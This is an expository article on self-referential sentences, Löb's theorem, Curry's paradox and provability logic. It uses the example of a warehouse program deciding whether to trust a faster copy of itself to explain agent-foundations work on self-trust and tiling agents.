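# Self-referential sentences, modal fixed points and reflective consistency in self-modifying agents

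## How a formal agent can refer to its own beliefs

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own code, or write a new program and hand control to it. Logicians and researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, use such agents to study how far a reasoner can trust its own reasoning. Much of the answer depends on self-referential sentences, whose mathematical theory dates from the 1930s.

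Suppose a program that runs a warehouse has written a faster version of itself and must decide whether to switch to it. Tests on last year's orders answer part of the question, but the new version will meet situations that no test covered, and there it will act on its own conclusions. The program therefore needs some reason to think those conclusions will be true. *Tiling agents*, a short reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes this kind of trust as a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. An agent "tiles" when it approves successors built like itself, they approve theirs, and so on. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that the earlier work on tiling concerned logical agents, which must prove that their actions meet some criterion.

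If the copy starts from the same axioms as the original and reasons by the same rules, then "whatever the copy concludes is true" means nearly the same as "whatever I conclude is true". So the program can express the question about the handover only if its language has sentences about its own beliefs.

Simpler tasks need such sentences too. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, imagines a robot that stacks blocks and knows where the black, white and dotted ones are. A user asks it to put a striped block on the dotted one. The robot has no information about any striped block, so it would be sensible to ask, but it must first recognize that it doesn't know. Once an agent's model of the world includes the agent, the model is part of what it represents, and sentences can then refer to themselves.

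### Belief as what a theory proves

A formal agent consists of a theory (axioms and rules of proof) and a rule that turns what the theory proves into actions, for example "switch to the copy if you have proved that the copy fills every order". The agent believes p when its theory proves p. Logicians usually write this as □p and call □ the belief operator.

Suppose the block-stacking robot has two axioms: the dotted block is on the black one, and no two blocks are on each other. The sentence "the black block is not on the dotted one" is not stored in its memory, but the robot can derive it in a couple of steps. Bolander distinguishes explicit knowledge, which the agent has as an axiom, from implicit knowledge, which it has only as a theorem. Belief in the implicit sense is an idealisation, because it includes every consequence of the agent's axioms, however long the proof, and no person believes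 everything that follows from their beliefs. It is still the right notion for the warehouse program, which has to account for everything the copy might ever conclude.

Six principles describe how belief might behave. An everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) can illustrate them. Zoe can hear a yard but not see it. The hen in the yard always clucks, and the dog, if there is one, never barks.

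| Principle | Formula | Zoe's case |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | from p, infer □p | Logic proves "there is a dog in the yard or there is not", so Zoe believes it. |
| Distribution (K) | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | She believes that clucking means a hen, and that something is clucking, so she believes that there is a hen. |
| Positive introspection (4) | □p → □□p | She believes that there is a hen, and believes that she believes it. |
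| Negative introspection (5) | ¬□p → □¬□p | She does not believe that there is a dog, and believes that she does not. |
| Belief consistency (D) | ¬(□p ∧ □¬p) | She does not believe both that there is a dog and that there is none. |
| Truth (T) | □p → p | If she believes that there is a hen, there is one. |

Necessitation is the rule that the agent believes every theorem of the theory. It is easy to confuse with the implication p → □p, which is absurd because it would make Zoe believe there is a dog in the yard whenever there is one, even if the dog is silent. Negative introspection is harder for a proof-based agent than the table suggests. Such an agent can confirm that it believes p by finding a proof of p, but no finite search through proofs can show that p has no proof, so the agent would need some other argument that none exists.

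Nobody can know a falsehood, but a recording of a hen would be enough to give Zoe a false belief. Bolander therefore accepts axiom T as a natural principle for knowledge but doubts that it is realistic for belief. He lists □(□p → p) as a separate principle, which for belief means that the agent believes its own beliefs are true. An agent's beliefs can all be true without the agent believing that they are, as with a modest person who happens never to be wrong. This difference matters a great deal for the warehouse program.

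Axioms D and T correspond to consistency and soundness, respectively. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a man who believes that his train leaves at nine when it leaves at eight has a false belief, but his beliefs may still be consistent.

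Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem in Coq*, calls a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves that some natural number has a certain property and also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number lacks it. Such a theory can still be consistent, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the statements about individual numbers, but it cannot be true of the natural numbers. Consistency alone is therefore not enough for the handover, because a consistent copy could prove that an order has shipped when it is still on the shelf.

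### Operator or predicate

There are two ways to put belief into a formal language, and only one of them yields self-reference without further help.

The first treats belief as an operator, □, which attaches to a sentence the way "not" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's grammar for such a language starts with atomic sentences and builds negations, conjunctions and belief statements from existing formulas. Every formula is therefore longer than the formulas inside it, so no formula can contain itself. One can postulate a sentence c and add an axiom that makes c equivalent to some statement about □c, but this is an extra assumption, because nothing in propositional modal logic (the logic of "and", "not" and □) produces such a c.

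The second approach treats belief as a predicate, like "is long" or "is in French". Predicates apply to names of things, so the x in Bel(x) must be the name of a sentence. If ⌜p⌝ is the name of p, then Bel(⌜p⌝) means that the agent believes p. A variable can replace the name, which lets the agent generalise over sentences. For example, "Bill knows everything Sue knows" becomes ∀x (Know_Sue(x) → Know_Bill(x)). Bolander uses this sentence as an example of what the operator approach cannot express, at least without higher-order logic. The warehouse program needs sentences of this form, such as "the copy proves nothing that I do not prove".

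Most work on knowledge and belief still uses operators. One reason is that propositional modal logic is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether a given formula is a theorem, while full predicate logic is not. The more important reason, according to Bolander, is that the predicate approach is prone to inconsistency. But he also cites work by several logicians in which operator languages ran into the same inconsistencies once they could encode sentences and substitute into them.

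### Building a sentence about itself

Besides a belief predicate, the agent needs names for its own sentences and a way to construct a sentence that, in effect, contains its own name. Kurt Gödel supplied both in 1931, using only arithmetic.

The first step is to assign a number to each symbol of the language. In the scheme Bolander takes from a standard textbook, the opening bracket gets 3 and the negation sign gets 9. A string of symbols is then coded as the product of the first primes (2, 3, 5 and so on), each raised to the number of the symbol in that position. The two-symbol string "¬(" has the code 2⁹ × 3³ = 13,824. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, so one can recover the string from its code. Any language of arithmetic has a term for each number (0 preceded by the right number of successor signs), and the term for the code of p serves as its name, ⌜p⌝.

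The next step is substitution. Let φ(x) be a formula with a blank x, such as "x has fewer than twenty symbols". Its diagonalisation, φ(⌜φ⌝), is the result of putting the formula's own code into the blank. In this example, it is "the formula 'x has fewer than twenty symbols' has fewer than twenty symbols". The code of the diagonalisation can be computed mechanically from the code of φ. Even Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication without the principle of induction, can represent every such calculation. It therefore has a formula Diag(x, y), meaning "y is the code of the diagonalisation of x". The theory proves every correct instance of this formula, and proves for each one that the y is unique.

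The diagonal lemma puts these together. Choose any property B(x) that the language can express. The lemma gives a sentence G for which the theory proves

G ↔ B(⌜G⌝).

To construct G, as Bailitis does, let F(x) be the formula "there is a y such that Diag(x, y) and B(y)", which means that the diagonalisation of x has property B. Then let G be F(⌜F⌝), the diagonalisation of F.

For one direction, suppose G. Then some diagonalisation of F has property B. The theory proves that G is the only diagonalisation of F, so G has property B. For the other direction, suppose that G has property B. The theory proves that G is the diagonalisation of F, so some diagonalisation of F has property B, which is what G expresses.

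The philosopher W. V. Quine found a way for an English sentence to refer to itself without using the words "this sentence". Adapted to Zoe, his example is: "yields a sentence that Zoe does not believe when appended to its own quotation" yields a sentence that Zoe does not believe when appended to its own quotation. The example describes how to construct a sentence, and anyone who follows the description ends up with the example itself.

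G contains the code of F, not its own code. The lemma gives an equivalence that the theory can prove, and Bolander notes that G at least behaves like a self-referential sentence. An agent that reasons by proof needs only this equivalence. If B(x) is "the agent does not believe x", then G is equivalent to "the agent does not believe G", which Bolander calls a formal knower sentence. If B(x) is "if the agent believes x, then q", then G is a Curry sentence for q.

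Any theory that includes Robinson arithmetic and has a belief predicate contains all the self-referential sentences about belief that the diagonal lemma yields, whatever its designer intended. Such sentences can also arise without the lemma. Bolander's robot might record its ignorance of the striped block as "I know no sentence about the striped block", where a sentence is about a thing if it contains the thing's name. This sentence contains the block's name, so it is itself about the block. If the robot knew it, the robot would know a sentence about the block, and the sentence would be false.

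### A program that has its own source code

A program can read its own code from the file that stores it, but only if the file is there and nobody has altered it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows that a program can obtain its own text without relying on anything outside itself. For any program P with two inputs, the first of them a program text, there is a program E that, on input y, does exactly what P does on the inputs E and y.

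The construction closely follows the diagonal lemma. For any program text q that expects two inputs, let S(q) be the one-input program "run q, with the text q as the first input and the user's input as the second". Producing S(q) from q only requires pasting text. Let R be the program that, on inputs q and y, computes S(q) and then runs P on S(q) and y. Let E = S(R). When E runs on y, it runs R on the text of R and y. R then computes S(R), which is E, and runs P on E and y. Here S corresponds to diagonalisation, R to the formula F, and E to the sentence G.

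Two lines of Python show the trick at its smallest:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a hole in it, marked %r. The second fills the hole with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is the program's exact text. Replacing "print" with another procedure in both lines makes the program pass its text to that procedure instead. The warehouse program could use this method to compare its own code with the copy's line by line, or to try to prove what the theorem prover inside that code will and will not prove.

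### What arithmetic proves about its own proofs

So far, Bel has been a predicate that can be given any axioms. But if an agent's beliefs are the theorems of its theory, Bel(x) means "the theory proves x", which is a statement about numbers, so its properties follow from arithmetic. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which adds induction to the basic laws of addition and multiplication. Proofs are strings of symbols, so they have codes too. Let Proof(n, x) mean that n codes a proof of the sentence with code x, which a computer can check for any given n and x. Then Prov(x) is "there is an n such that Proof(n, x)".

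The logician Martin Löb, in a paper of 1955, isolated three facts about this predicate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes them as a useful modification of the more complicated conditions that Hilbert and Bernays had introduced in 1939. They are known as the derivability conditions:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves A, then it proves Prov(⌜A⌝).
2. Peano arithmetic proves Prov(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜B⌝)).
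3. Peano arithmetic proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝).

If we write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), these conditions are necessitation, distribution (K) and positive introspection (4). The first holds because a proof of A is a finite object with a code n, and Peano arithmetic can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of A. The second holds because adding one line to a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A gives a proof of B, and Peano arithmetic can describe that operation on codes. The third, which Sevilla Molina calls "renecessitation" in *Provability predicate*, requires Peano arithmetic to carry out the argument for the first condition within itself, for all proofs at once instead of for one given proof, and this takes more than calculation. Bailitis reports that Robinson arithmetic is enough for the diagonal lemma but may be too weak for the second and third conditions.

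The three conditions let us reason about provability without using code numbers. Any derivation that uses only logic, necessitation, K and 4 becomes correct reasoning about Peano arithmetic when □ is read as Prov. Modal provability logic, known as GL, grew out of this observation. D, 5 and T are not among the three conditions, though every instance of T is true of Peano arithmetic because Peano arithmetic is sound. In the same paper, Löb answered the separate question of whether Peano arithmetic can prove those instances.

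## Curry sentences and Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem says that Peano arithmetic proves □q → q only if it proves q, where □q means "q is provable in Peano arithmetic". For a formal agent that believes what it can prove, □q → q expresses self-trust about q, since it means "if I believe q, then q is true". The agent therefore can't prove that its belief in q would be correct unless it can also prove q itself. The proof of Löb's theorem adapts Curry's paradox, replacing truth with provability.

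### Curry's paradox

The logician Haskell Curry published the paradox in 1942 as a problem for theories of properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), the version about truth appeared in 1955, in papers by the philosopher Peter Geach and by Löb.

Let q be any sentence, such as "all numbers are prime", and let c be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then q". Then c ↔ (True(c) → q). Assume also that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes, so that True(c) ↔ c. The argument takes eight lines:

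1. Suppose True(c).
2. Then c, by the principle about truth.
3. Then True(c) → q, because c is equivalent to this conditional.
4. Then q, from lines 1 and 3.
5. Lines 1 to 4 derive q from True(c), so True(c) → q holds without the supposition.
6. Then c, because c is equivalent to line 5.
7. Then True(c), by the principle about truth.
8. Then q, from lines 5 and 7.

So all numbers are prime. The argument works for any q, so it proves every sentence of the language.

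The more familiar liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") ends in a contradiction, and some logicians respond by weakening the logic of "not" so that a contradiction no longer entails everything. That doesn't block Curry's paradox. Löb (1955) pointed out in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* that its derivation never uses the word "not", so it can also reveal inconsistency in formal systems with no symbol for negation. Geach concluded that anyone who wants to keep the simple principle about truth must change the rules for "if". In ordinary logic the liar is a special case of Curry's paradox, because "not p" amounts to "if p, then 0 = 1", which makes the liar sentence the Curry sentence for "0 = 1".

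The usual response is to give up the principle that True(⌜p⌝) ↔ p for every sentence p. The diagonal lemma supplies c in any theory that includes a little arithmetic, so no such theory with ordinary logic can prove every instance of this principle for a predicate True in its own language and remain consistent. The logician Alfred Tarski proposed a hierarchy of languages in which each truth predicate applies only to sentences at lower levels.

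### From truth to provability

Theories of arithmetic have a predicate □ for their own provability, so we can replace True with □ in the Curry sentence, which gives c ↔ (□c → q). If □ is read as belief, c means "if I believe this sentence, then q".

The argument now breaks at line 2, which would infer c from □c. That inference requires the truth axiom T, which is not one of the derivability conditions. Line 7 is less of a problem because, although c → □c is not a general principle either, the argument would by then have proved c without any supposition, so necessitation would give □c.

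A weaker form of lines 1 to 4 survives. Suppose the agent believes c. It also believes that c is equivalent to □c → q, so it believes □c → q. It believes □c by positive introspection, so it believes q by distribution. The truth version derived q here, but this version derives only □q. The only missing step is from □q to q, which Löb's theorem assumes.

Suppose, then, that a theory satisfies the three derivability conditions and proves □q → q. Every line below is a theorem of it.

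| Line | Theorem | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c ↔ (□c → q) | Fixed point, from the diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(c → (□c → q)) | Necessitation, from line 1 |
| 3 | □c → □(□c → q) | K, from line 2 |
| 4 | □(□c → q) → (□□c → □q) | K |
| 5 | □c → □□c | 4 |
| 6 | □c → □q | Propositional logic, from lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □q → q | Hypothesis |
| 8 | □c → q | Propositional logic, from lines 6 and 7 |
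| 9 | c | Propositional logic, from lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □c | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | q | Modus ponens, from lines 8 and 10 |

Löb's paper lists five conditions on the provability predicate, but Halbach and Visser note in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014) that the proof needs only these three. When Bailitis formalised the argument in Coq, a program that checks proofs, he treated the three conditions and the fixed point as assumptions about □ and did not define □ itself.

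### The Curry sentence is self-trust

The hypothesis enters only at line 7, so □c → □q holds for every q, including those about which the agent has no self-trust. The converse is easier. A conditional is true whenever its second half is, so q → (□c → q) is a tautology, and line 1 turns it into q → c. Necessitation and K then give □q → □c. Together:

□c ↔ □q

*Löb's Lemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, isolates this result and explains it informally: from the perspective of writing proofs, c has no content except q. Since □c and □q are equivalent, □q can replace □c in line 1, which gives the central fact about Curry sentences:

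> **c ↔ (□q → q)**

The Curry sentence for q is provably equivalent to self-trust about q. The derivation uses only the fixed point, necessitation, K and 4.

The Curry sentence on the left side looks like a logician's trick because it is constructed to refer to itself. It is equivalent to the right side, "if I believe q, then q", which looks like an ordinary and rather modest statement of confidence. An agent that accepts this statement has already accepted an equivalent of the Curry sentence, so it can't avoid the paradoxical-looking sentence by declining to think about self-referential sentences.

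The agent can prove c exactly when it can prove q, but c can be true when q is false. If q is false and the agent cannot prove it, then □q is false, so □q → q is true, and so is the equivalent sentence c. For a sound agent, c is true for every q, even when the agent cannot prove c.

The agent can also prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself. Applying necessitation and K to the central equivalence gives □c ↔ □(□q → q). Since □c is equivalent to □q, it follows that

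□(□q → q) → □q.

For every q, if the agent believes that its belief in q would be correct, it believes q. This is the characteristic axiom of GL.

### Two cases: consistency and a safe successor

Let q be "0 = 1". Arithmetic refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that the theory is consistent. The Curry sentence is "if I believe this sentence, then 0 = 1", or more simply "I do not believe this sentence", which is Gödel's sentence from 1931. By the central equivalence, Gödel's sentence is provably equivalent to the theory's consistency. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory that satisfies the derivability conditions proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

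Gödel noticed part of the connection in a 1933 paper, which Halbach and Visser quote. He remarked that a system containing arithmetic cannot prove □p → p for every p, since the instance where p is a falsehood such as 0 = 1 would give the system's consistency. This leaves open whether the system could prove □p → p for other sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in Peano arithmetic, then it is true" only if it also proves the conjecture.

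Conversely, one can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose a theory proves □q → q, and add ¬q to it as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□q, i.e. that the original theory does not prove q. But the original theory fails to prove q exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, and arithmetic proves this equivalence. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The original theory therefore proves q.

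Now let q be s, "my successor is safe", where the successor is the warehouse program's faster copy. Here "safe" means that the copy never sends an order to the wrong address, and the program switches to the copy once it has proved s. The designer trusts the program's axioms and adds the principle "if I can prove that the copy is safe, then it is safe". This seems harmless, because the principle doesn't assert that the copy is safe and seems to express only confidence in the program's proofs.

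Suppose "I can prove" covers everything the program can now prove, including proofs that use the new principle. The program constructs the sentence c, "if I can prove this sentence, then the copy is safe". By line 6 of the proof, if c is provable then s is provable, and by the new principle s is then true. So if c is provable, the copy is safe. This conditional is c itself, so the program has proved c. It concludes that c is provable, and therefore that the copy is safe, and it switches.

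No step of this argument uses the copy's code, so it would also work for a copy that sends every order to the wrong address. If the designer had also added the same principle for "the copy is not safe", the program would have proved that too, and its beliefs would be inconsistent.

The designer can avoid this by letting "I can prove" refer only to the original axioms. If those axioms are true, so is the principle, and adding it causes no contradiction. But the program's beliefs are now the theorems of the enlarged theory, and the principle does not cover all of them. The program still has to reason about what the copy's code does to get real evidence that the copy is safe, and once that reasoning proves s, self-trust about s adds nothing.

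This kind of situation made the theorem important in agent foundations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied idealised agents, and its *New report* (2015) introduces an exposition of the theorem that Patrick LaVictoire wrote for the institute. LaVictoire writes that the institute is interested in the theorem because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

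### Henkin's question

Löb's theorem came from work on a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952, in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Henkin asked whether a sentence h that expresses its own provability, so that h ↔ □h, is provable, or whether the theory can neither prove nor refute it. Gödel's sentence, which denies its own provability, is unprovable if the theory is consistent. The status of h is less obvious. If the theory proves h, then h is true, and if it does not, then h is false, and both possibilities seem coherent.

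Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula P(x) used to express provability. He required only that the theory prove P(n) exactly when it proves the sentence with code n. Halbach and Visser explain his point with two simpler examples that Henkin suggested, both of which meet this requirement. In the first, P(x) is "x = k or Prov(x)", with k chosen to be the code of the sentence P(k). The theory proves P(k), because k = k. In the second, P(x) is "x ≠ k and Prov(x)", with k again chosen to be the code of P(k). The theory refutes this sentence, because k ≠ k is false.

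In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to k" is a different proposition from "provable", even if both apply to the same sentences. He wanted to know whether the sentence built from the standard predicate, Prov, is provable. Löb showed the following year that it is. The theory proves h ↔ □h for Henkin's sentence h, so it proves □h → h, and Löb's theorem then gives h.

Löb's first draft proved this only for Henkin's sentence. A footnote in the published paper credits the general theorem to a suggestion by the referee, who also pointed out the resulting paradox in natural language. When Visser later asked, Henkin confirmed that he had been the referee.

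The answer holds for every predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, and for every sentence that the theory proves equivalent to its own provability. Kreisel's refutable example is not a counterexample because its predicate violates distribution. A result this general is unusual. Halbach and Visser's *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* describes how the behaviour of self-referential sentences can depend on the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the construction of the fixed point. A formal agent's belief predicate can likewise pick out exactly the sentences that the agent proves and still fail to support the reasoning in Löb's proof, so a designer has to check the derivability conditions as well as the list of beliefs.

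### Programs that interpret themselves

In *Löb's Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016) read the theorem as a statement about programming languages. They use the Curry-Howard correspondence, which matches propositions with types and proofs with programs. A type specifies what kind of value a program produces. A proof of A → B corresponds to a program that turns any value of type A into a value of type B. A false proposition corresponds to an empty type, which has no values. The programs must always finish, since otherwise a program that runs forever could be given the empty type.

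In this setting, □X is the type of source code for programs that produce an X. A program of type □X → X takes that code and returns an X. An interpreter does this by running the code, so self-trust about X corresponds to an interpreter for programs of type X.

Löb's theorem then becomes a procedure that takes any program f of type □X → X and produces a value of type X. If the language had an interpreter for every type, it would have one for the empty type, and the procedure would use it to produce a value of the empty type, which has no values. So a language that obeys Löb's theorem and whose programs always terminate cannot contain an interpreter for all of its own programs.

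The recipe reuses the construction behind Kleene's recursion theorem. Let g be a program that takes a program text t and passes the text "run t on the text t" to f. When g runs on its own text, f receives a description of the computation whose result it must return. A commenter on *Löb's Lemma* points out that this is basically the Y combinator, the standard device for producing recursion in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language.

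If f is an interpreter, it runs the text, which runs g on its own text, which calls f again, and so on forever. If f only inspects the text, it can finish. Python can have an interpreter written in Python because the language allows programs that never finish, such as this one.

Gross and colleagues use the same comparison to explain what goes wrong when truth replaces provability. They sketch Python code that constructs the type corresponding to the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". This code finishes because it only has to quote its own text. For "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", the code has to evaluate its text instead, which starts the same construction again, so it never finishes.

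Brown and Palsberg's self-interpreter for System Fω, a typed language in which every program terminates, is an apparent counterexample to this limit. Gross and colleagues explain that the interpreter's representation of programs has no separate syntax for types, so Löb's theorem does not carry over to it in the required form. The limit applies to languages that obey the theorem, and termination alone does not guarantee that a language does.

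The entry *Löb's theorem* in nLab, a mathematics wiki, describes a variant of the theorem that makes recursion safe. The variant replaces □ with "later", so if X follows from having X later, then X holds. Programmers can use this to define a process in terms of its own future output, such as an endless stream of numbers in which each number depends on the ones before it.

### Giving up contraction

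Some logicians respond to Curry's paradox by keeping the simple principle about truth and changing the logic. Their main target is contraction, the rule for inferring A → B from A → (A → B). The paradox relies on contraction because it uses the supposition True(c) twice, once to derive the conditional True(c) → q and once to apply it. Bimbó (2006), in *Curry-Type Paradoxes*, says that, roughly, the paradox needs only contraction and modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and A → B. In 1954, the logician Moh proposed giving up contraction.

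The philosopher Graham Priest, in an essay in *Inference* (2021), compares Curry's argument with the proof of Löb's theorem and finds contraction at the same point in both. In the table above, line 6 uses contraction without stating it. Lines 3, 4 and 5 give □c → (□c → □q), which contraction reduces to □c → □q. In the program version, g uses the text t twice, as the program to run and as its input.

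Priest thinks this similarity should make us doubt the standard view, which accepts Löb's theorem and rejects the principle about truth. Supporters of that view hold that the principle about truth has false instances, but they agree that every instance of □A → A is true when the axioms are. Priest argues that if an axiom system is meant to capture the truths of arithmetic, we should expect some system to prove these instances too. Such a system would have to block Löb's proof, and the only plausible places to block it are contraction and modus ponens.

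An agent that reasoned without contraction could trust itself about every sentence, but the restriction has a serious drawback. Suppose the warehouse program knows that a pallet weighs 300 kilograms and uses this fact to choose a forklift and again to choose a shelf. In the stricter contraction-free logics, a conclusion that needs a premise twice follows only from two copies of that premise. This rule makes sense for coins, which a person can spend only once, but a fact about a pallet is still available after the program uses it.

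The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the paradox also describes a weaker approach, which lets the agent use a supposition twice but rejects the step from "B follows from A" to "A → B". The agent could then suppose that a shelf is full and work out that the next pallet must wait, but it could not conclude "if the shelf is full, the next pallet must wait". Losing that step would seriously limit a planner that considers many possible situations in advance.

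Dropping contraction also has less obvious drawbacks. In ordinary logic, an agent that adds its conclusions to its premises can derive nothing it could not derive before, which is part of what logicians mean by calling consequence a closure relation. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* cite a result by David Ripley that many contraction-free theories lack a consequence relation of this kind. It would then be less clear what "everything the agent is committed to believing" means. Priest suspects that many standard results about numbers would be unprovable without contraction, though he adds that logicians have investigated such theories very little. An agent that reasons about its own proofs through arithmetic would need some of those results to establish K and 4 for itself.

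Priest considers it more promising to give up modus ponens. Some inconsistent theories of arithmetic prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □A → A. They also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation, but their logic keeps this contradiction from implying every sentence. It is still unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence. These theories show that universal self-trust need not make an agent believe everything. But the agent would have contradictory beliefs about some sentences, and it could not in general act on "if the test passes, switch" together with "the test passes". For the warehouse program, a proof that the copy is safe would no longer rule out a proof that it is unsafe.

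## Modal fixed points

The Curry sentence for q is equivalent to □q → q, which contains no self-reference. More generally, any sentence that refers to itself only through its own provability is equivalent to a sentence about provability without self-reference, which a short calculation produces. This is the fixed-point theorem of GL, the modal logic of provability.

### GL and Solovay's theorem

The formulas of GL consist of sentence letters, the connectives of propositional logic and □. They may also contain ⊤, which stands for a trivial truth such as 0 = 0, and ⊥, which stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The axioms are:

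- every tautology of propositional logic;
- distribution (K), □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- the Löb axiom, □(□A → A) → □A.

The rules are modus ponens and necessitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives positive introspection from these rules and the Löb axiom by substituting A ∧ □A for A in the axiom. Suppose the agent believes A. Then it believes that if it believed A ∧ □A, A ∧ □A would be true. By the Löb axiom it believes A ∧ □A, and therefore believes □A.

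An agent can prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, and the Löb axiom is the modal form of that version. The axiom first appeared in print in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics.

Replacing the letters of a modal formula with arithmetic sentences, and reading □ as provability in Peano arithmetic, turns the formula into a sentence of arithmetic. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence obtained from it in this way. It is easy to show that Peano arithmetic proves all these sentences if GL proves the formula, because Peano arithmetic satisfies the derivability conditions and can prove Löb's theorem about itself. The hard part is showing that if GL does not prove the formula, Peano arithmetic fails to prove at least one of the sentences.

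The theorem is useful because GL is decidable and Peano arithmetic is not. The memory needed to decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL grows only polynomially with the formula's length. GL also describes provability in many theories besides Peano arithmetic, including every sound theory that has some induction and proves that 2ˣ exists for every x. Giving the warehouse program stronger but still true axioms therefore changes what it can prove about orders and shelves, but not the general laws of its reasoning about its own proofs.

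### Kripke models

A Kripke model consists of worlds, arrows between them (the accessibility relation), and a record of which letters are true at each world. "Not", "and" and "if" work in the usual way within each world. □A is true at a world if all the arrows from that world lead to worlds where A is true. For a formal agent, the arrows from a world lead to the situations consistent with the agent's beliefs in that world.

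An end world has no outgoing arrows. Every formula □A is true there because no arrow leads to a world where A is false. Even □⊥ is true, so an end world represents a situation in which the agent believes everything. A consistent agent cannot prove that it is not in that situation.

The finite models of GL satisfy two conditions. First, the arrows are transitive, meaning that if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one also leads from u to w. This makes positive introspection true, because whatever holds at every world one step away also holds at every world two steps away. Second, no world has an arrow to itself. This rules out longer loops too, since transitivity would give each world on a loop an arrow to itself.

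Loops would make the Löb axiom, □(□q → q) → □q, false. Suppose there is a single world with an arrow to itself, and q is false there. Then □q is false, so □q → q is true. Because the only arrow leads back to this world, □(□q → q) is also true, so the axiom has a true antecedent and a false consequent.

The axiom holds in finite models without loops. Suppose □A is false at a world w, so that A is false at some world after w. Every path in such a model ends, so we can choose a last such world v, with A false at v and true at every world after it. Then □A is true at v and A is false, so □A → A is false at v. Since v is after w, □(□A → A) is false at w. So □(□A → A) is false whenever □A is, as the axiom requires.

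Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves a formula if and only if the formula is true at every world of every finite, transitive model without loops. He didn't know at the time that GL was connected to arithmetic. Solovay's proof takes a formula that GL does not prove, starts with such a model in which the formula is false at some world, and constructs arithmetic sentences that represent the model's worlds.

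A drawing of a small model is therefore enough to show that GL lacks a principle. Axioms D and T both fail at an end world, where the agent believes every sentence and its negation. Negative introspection fails in a model with one arrow, from u to an end world where p is false. At u the agent does not believe p, but it also does not believe that it lacks this belief, because □p is true at the end world.

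### The theorem and its proofs

Suppose that every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) stands inside a □. The theorem has two halves:

There is a formula H that does not contain p, and whose letters all occur in A(p), such that GL proves H ↔ A(H). This formula is unique up to provable equivalence, meaning that if GL also proves J ↔ A(J), then GL proves H ↔ J.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that modal fixed points exist, and the theorem is usually named after them. Claudio Bernardi, de Jongh and Sambin independently proved that the fixed points are unique. Alberucci and Facchini, in *On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic*, place the uniqueness result after the existence result, but Craig Smoryński remembers the opposite order. In a 2012 mailing-list post, *speaking of provability logic*, he recalls that de Jongh told him in Amsterdam about a uniqueness proof from joint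 work with Löb. Smoryński replied that existence ought to follow by Beth's theorem, which says roughly that if some conditions settle the truth value of a letter, then a formula without that letter defines it. Nobody had proved Beth's theorem for GL, so he set out to prove it himself.

Uniqueness is easier to prove than existence. Johan van Benthem's *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic* proves it using models. Suppose H and J both satisfy the equation but differ at some world, and let w be a last such world. H and J agree at every world later than w. Because p occurs only inside □, the truth value of A(p) at a world depends only on the truth values of p at later worlds, so A(H) and A(J) have the same truth value at w. But H is equivalent to A(H) and J to A(J), so H and J also agree at w, which is a contradiction.

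We can use the same fact about A(p) to compute a solution in any given model. At an end world every boxed formula is true, which determines the truth value of A(p) and hence of p. We then do the same at the worlds whose arrows lead only to end worlds, and so on upwards. Van Benthem compares this to the recursion theorem in set theory, which justifies defining a function at each set from its values on the members of that set.

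Finding the right pattern of truth values in each model does not guarantee that a single formula H gives the right pattern in every model, however large. De Jongh found an example where no such formula exists. Let MOST A mean that A is true at more than half of the worlds the arrows lead to, and consider p ↔ MOST ¬p on the natural numbers, with arrows from each number to all smaller ones. No arrows leave 0, so p is false there. It is true at 1, whose only arrow leads to 0. It is false at 2, where only one of the two arrows leads to a world without p, and true at 3, where two of the three arrows do. The solution makes p true at exactly the odd numbers, but no formula built from MOST and the propositional connectives defines the odd numbers.

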